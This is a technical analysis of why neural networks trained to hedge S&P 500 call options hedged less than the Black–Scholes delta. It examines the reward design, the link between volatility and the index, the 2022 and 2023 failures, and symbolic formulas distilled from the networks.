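The last three columns compare results with the formula's. Downside variance counts only bad outcomes, while ordinary variance also counts unusually good ones. Downside variance fell by more than chance would explain in every year except 2018 and 2022. The only clear change in ordinary variance was a rise in 2023.

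The comparison looks sound. The network and the formula hedged the same options on the same days at the same prices, and Zernikov recalculated the formula's delta daily from the current implied volatility. The interest rate is worth checking, because the formula used a one-year rate for options that mostly had one to three months left. For a two-month option with a volatility of 20%, an error of half a percentage point in the rate moves the delta by about 0.004. That is far too little to explain a gap of 0.03, but it matters more for the 2017 gap of 0.009.

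### Whether training failed

Bad luck in training is unlikely to explain nine gaps in the same direction. If each network had been equally likely to hedge too much or too little, all nine would have fallen below the formula about one time in 500 (0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002, counting only that direction). But the networks weren't independent. Each one trained on nearly all of its predecessor's data with the same code, so a systematic fault could have affected all of them.

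Zernikov also trained two more sets of networks with different seeds. The main results in the two difficult years were similar.

| Result compared with the formula | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in 2022 | −1.905 | −3.199 | −1.969 |
| Downside variance in 2023 | −15% | −16% | −15% |
| Ordinary variance in 2023 | +69% | +69% | +98% |

The fall in reward in 2022 and the rise in ordinary variance in 2023 are statistically significant for all three seeds. The improvement in downside variance in 2023 is significant at the 5% level only for the first seed. These results make chance an unlikely cause of the bad years, but they are only indirect evidence about the hedge gap, which Zernikov reports only for the first seed. Publishing the gap for the other two seeds would be an easy improvement.

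Every network trained for 20,000 episodes, so comparing seeds cannot rule out that all the runs stopped too early. The developers could continue a few runs for twice as long and see whether the gap shrinks. Without retraining, they could also add 0.03 to every hedge a network chose and recalculate the reward on its training data. A higher reward would mean that the optimiser had missed a better solution.

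### Whether the reward caused the smaller hedge

Someone who owns a call and shorts too little of the index gains when the index rises. A one-sided reward does not penalize those gains, and the leftover exposure tends to earn money in a market that usually rises. The networks' average profit was higher than the formula's in eight of the nine years. The smaller hedge could therefore be partly a bet on a rising market.

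Simulations show that a reward can have this effect even in a market with constant volatility. *Deep Hedging of Long-Term Financial Derivatives* (2020) used networks to hedge a ten-year guarantee in such a market. Replacing a penalty on all errors with a penalty on losses only raised the average exposure to the share price from −0.10 to 0.18 with yearly trading, and from −0.10 to −0.01 with monthly trading. The effect was smaller with more frequent trading, so it may be smaller still for Zernikov's networks, which traded daily.

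François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, tested how far this can go. Their networks hedged a call that a trader had sold, in a simulated market based on the S&P 500. They changed only the share of outcomes included in the objective. The option cost 3.16, and the last column gives the average profit from the difference between the network's positions and those of an ordinary delta hedge.

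| Outcomes in the objective | Rank correlation with the delta hedge | Average profit from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 0.97 | −0.37 |
| Worst 15% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Worst 50% | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| Worst 99% | −0.27 | 1.37 |

With the two broader objectives, the networks had mostly stopped hedging and were speculating. Zernikov's networks did not go that far, since their hedges stayed within about 0.05 of the formula's on average. Speculation could still account for some of that small gap.

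The most direct test would be retraining the networks with a reward that penalises gains and losses equally. If the gap disappeared, the reward would be the main cause. A second retraining would keep the original reward but remove the index's average rise from the training data. *Deep Hedging* (2021) shows why this could help. Under one common objective, and without trading costs, a learned hedge is the sum of a true hedge and a profit-seeking part unrelated to the option. Training in an adjusted market where trading earns no average profit removes the profit-seeking part.

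Whether the reward is a method error also depends on the user. A trader who only wants to avoid losses may be happy with it, but one who has promised to keep results stable needs a reward that counts gains as deviations too.

### Whether the market differs from the formula's assumptions

Share prices and volatility tend to move in opposite directions, so a call loses less in a falling market than the formula's delta predicts, and its owner needs a smaller short position. Hull and White (2017), in *Optimal delta hedging for options*, estimated a delta corrected for this effect, called the minimum-variance delta.

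Cao, Chen and Hull (2019), in *A Neural Network Approach to Understanding Implied Volatility Movements*, provide numbers that give an idea of its size. They fitted Hull and White's equation to about two million daily observations of S&P 500 calls from 2010 to 2017. For a three-month call with a delta near 0.5, a fall of 1.25% in the index goes with a rise of about 0.37 percentage points in implied volatility. If the index is at 100 and implied volatility is 20%, one more point of volatility adds about 0.20 to the price of the call. Ignoring the curvature of the option's price:

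```
call's fall at constant volatility:     0.52 × 1.25  =  0.65
gain from higher volatility:            0.37 × 0.20  =  0.07
call's actual fall:                     0.65 − 0.07  =  0.58
hedge that offsets it:                  0.58 / 1.25  =  0.46
```

The best hedge is 0.06 below the formula's 0.52. Cao and colleagues' own neural network predicts a weaker response on average, which would reduce the difference to about 0.045. Zernikov's gaps of 0.009 to 0.052 are averages over many kinds of calls, so they need not match this difference exactly, but they are about the right size.

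The gap also varies roughly as this explanation predicts. Cao and colleagues found that the correction should be 48% larger when the VIX, an index of the implied volatility of S&P 500 options, is above 19 than when it is between 13 and 19. Zernikov's networks departed furthest from the formula when implied volatility was high.

This is strong evidence that much of the difference between the network's hedge and the formula's was sensible. It isn't evidence that the environment changed recently, because researchers have documented the link between share prices and volatility since the 1970s. The formula's assumption of constant volatility did not fit this market, so the surprise came mainly from a mistaken expectation.

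How much of the smaller hedge is due to the reward remains uncertain because, for the owner of a call, the volatility effect and a bet on a rising index both favour hedging less. A trader who had sold the call would hedge by buying the index, so the volatility effect would still favour a smaller hedge, but a bet on a rise would favour a larger one. Retraining the networks for a seller would therefore help to separate the two causes. Some evidence already supports the volatility effect, since Ruf and Wang's fixed cut to the textbook hedge for calls reduced squared errors, which count gains and losses equally.

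### Why the smaller hedge lost reward in 2022

The S&P 500 fell by 19.9% in 2022. The index and the call both lost value on 54.7% of the daily intervals, the highest share in any test year. On those days, the formula's hedge recovered about 101% of the average loss on the call, while the network's recovered only 92%. The network lost 0.045 per day on average, and the formula gained 0.005.

When the index fell, increases in implied volatility offset only 7.9% of the call's loss from the index move, less than in any earlier test year. Market commentary from the time supports this. In *The VIX Index and Muted Volatility in 2022*, Phillips (2022) calculated that the VIX rose by 53% while the index fell by 20.5% in the first half of the year. The VIX had risen by 88% on average in earlier six-month falls of similar size.

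The VIX can understate how unusual the year was. Options with lower exercise prices normally have higher implied volatilities. When the stock index falls, the VIX puts more weight on those options, so it can rise without any option's implied volatility changing. *How Can Long Volatility Go Down When the VIX Index Goes Up?* (Cameron, Vestergaard and Mudan, 2022) reports that the implied volatility of an option with a fixed exercise price fell during the 2022 sell-off. Developers who checked only the VIX would have seen it rise and might have concluded that the usual relation still held.

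Days on which the index and the call both fell cost the network 5.47 units of reward per 21-day episode compared with the formula. It gained back 3.56 on all other days, which leaves the shortfall of about 1.9. If the average result on each kind of day had stayed the same, the network would have broken even with about 44% of bad days instead of 54.7%:

```
cost per unit share of bad days:       5.47 / 0.547  =  10.0
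gain per unit share of other days:     3.56 / 0.453  =   7.9
break-even share of bad days:          7.9 / (10.0 + 7.9)  =  0.44
```

The larger number of bad days was therefore enough to turn a small advantage into a loss. This result does not cleanly separate a change in the mix of days from a change in how volatility moves with the index, because a call is also more likely to lose value when the index falls if rising volatility offsets little of the loss.

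A simple benchmark supports the diagnosis that the 2022 failure was mainly due to a changed environment. Zernikov fitted a three-parameter correction like Hull and White's to data from the year before each test year. In 2022 its reward was 2.303 below that of the uncorrected formula, so the network's architecture and training cannot be the only reason for the failure. To strengthen the diagnosis, the developers could retrain the network on a sample of 2022 data and test it on the rest of that year. If the relation had changed, the new network should choose a larger hedge on similar days.

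### Why ordinary variance rose in 2023

In 2023 the network's reward was about the same as the formula's and its downside variance was 15% lower, but its ordinary variance was 69% higher (a log ratio of 0.527). Much of that increase reflects how well the formula did. The variance of a hedged position is the variance of the option plus that of the hedge, plus twice their covariance, which is negative when they offset each other:

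```
formula's variance in 2023  =  5.713 + 5.254 − 10.918  =  0.049
network's variance in 2023  =  0.049 × 1.69            ≈  0.083
```

The network's variance was below the formula's in most other years. The formula did unusually well that year because the index level alone explained 85.8% of the changes in option prices, the most in any test year, and the correlation between index moves and implied volatility was only −0.084. With so little volatility effect to correct for, the smaller hedge mostly added exposure to the index. When the index rose, this exposure produced unusually large gains, which increase ordinary variance but which the reward does not penalize.

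Other sources also describe an unusual market. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *What could explain the recent drop in VIX?*, note that the VIX stayed below its long-term average of about 20 for most of 2023. They suggest that banks dampened price swings when they hedged certain popular investment products. Cao and colleagues had found that when the VIX is as low as 13, a large rise in the stock index tends to accompany higher implied volatility, the reverse of the usual relation. A similar but milder pattern appeared in 2017, another calm year. The network's ordinary variance was higher with all three seeds, but significantly higher with only one.

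The 2023 result therefore reflects both a changed environment and a reward that did not target low ordinary variance. The Hull–White-style correction hints at their relative importance. It is designed to reduce variance in both directions, yet after fitting to 2022 it raised ordinary variance in 2023 by 31%. The network's increase was more than twice as large, but the difference could be due to chance. Retraining the network with a two-sided reward and testing it on 2023 would be more informative. If its variance were still well above the formula's, the one-sided reward could not be the whole explanation.

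### Formulas distilled from the network

To make the networks readable, Zernikov used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Each formula gives a correction to the Black–Scholes delta. The one for 2016 is:

```
hedge  =  Black–Scholes delta  +  σ × (e^m − 2.949)

m = 1.00,  σ = 0.20:     correction  =  0.20 × (2.718 − 2.949)  =  −0.046
m = 1.00,  σ = 0.40:     correction  =  0.40 × (2.718 − 2.949)  =  −0.092
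m = 1.10,  σ = 0.20:     correction  =  0.20 × (3.004 − 2.949)  =  +0.011
```

Here σ is the implied volatility and m is the index level, adjusted for interest and dividends, divided by the exercise price. The final hedge must lie between 0 and 1. A trader can see that the correction doubles when implied volatility doubles and changes sign when the index is well above the exercise price. For 2017 the correction was m − 1.045.

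The formulas match the networks less closely than the average correlation of 0.995 between their hedges suggests. Both largely follow the Black–Scholes delta, so the correlation would be high even if their corrections to it were quite different. The average absolute difference between a formula's hedge and the network's is 0.021, about two-thirds of the networks' average gap from Black–Scholes, which is 0.031. A formula can therefore show the general shape of the correction but may be a poor guide to an individual hedge.

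The formulas still worked well when Zernikov used them to trade. Averaged over the nine years, their reward was 1.131 above that of Black–Scholes, compared with 0.528 for the networks. Their downside variance was significantly lower in eight of the nine years, compared with seven for the networks. The formulas probably smoothed out some of the networks' irregularities.

The formulas earned more reward than the networks on new data, so the networks had not found the best hedge for their own objective. But the formulas also hedged less than Black–Scholes, by 0.055 on average over the cases used to fit them, so correcting the networks' irregularities did not eliminate the underhedging. This suggests that a training failure does not explain it, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the formulas began as imitations of the networks and would not have revealed a very different solution.

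The formulas failed in the same years. In 2022 their reward was 2.384 below that of Black–Scholes, a larger shortfall than the network's, and in 2023 their ordinary variance was significantly higher. They reproduced a correction learned in earlier years, and none of their inputs measured whether volatility was still rising when the index fell. Fitting separate formulas to three ranges of m only reduced the 2022 shortfall to 2.156.

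The networks also lacked that input, which may be a method error. The developers could retrain them with the recent correlation between the index and implied volatility as an input. That may not be enough, because the Hull–White-style correction used the previous year's relation and still failed in both 2022 and 2023. A measure based on the last few weeks might react faster, but it would be noisier.

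### Trading costs and the limits of the evidence

Zernikov set transaction costs to zero and used mid-prices, halfway between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Real traders pay part of the gap between those two prices, plus other costs, whenever they adjust a hedge. These costs could change both the hedge the network learns and the size of the advantage. When Pérez-Mendoza (2025) included transaction costs in training for portfolios of S&P 500 options, the network learned to leave its position unchanged in some conditions. Retraining Zernikov's networks with realistic costs would show whether the smaller hedge is still worthwhile.

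The explanation based on volatility also rests on a correlation. Implied volatility is calculated from the option's price, so the way a price change is divided between the index and volatility depends partly on that calculation. It does not prove that a fall in the index caused volatility to rise, or that the network responded to that relation. To test whether the network did, the developers could train networks with the same reward on two simulated markets with the same index movements, one with constant implied volatility and one in which it rises when the index falls. The difference between the networks' hedges would measure the effect of volatility. Any gap from the textbook hedge that remained at constant volatility would have to come from the reward, the index's average rise or the optimiser.

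The 2022 test also has fewer independent episodes than its total of 759, because many of them cover the same 21 days with different options. Only about 12 such periods fit in a year without overlapping. Zernikov's statistical tests allow for this by resampling whole periods, but a dozen periods from one market provide little evidence for deciding whether 2022 was exceptional or a kind of year that a hedger should expect occasionally.
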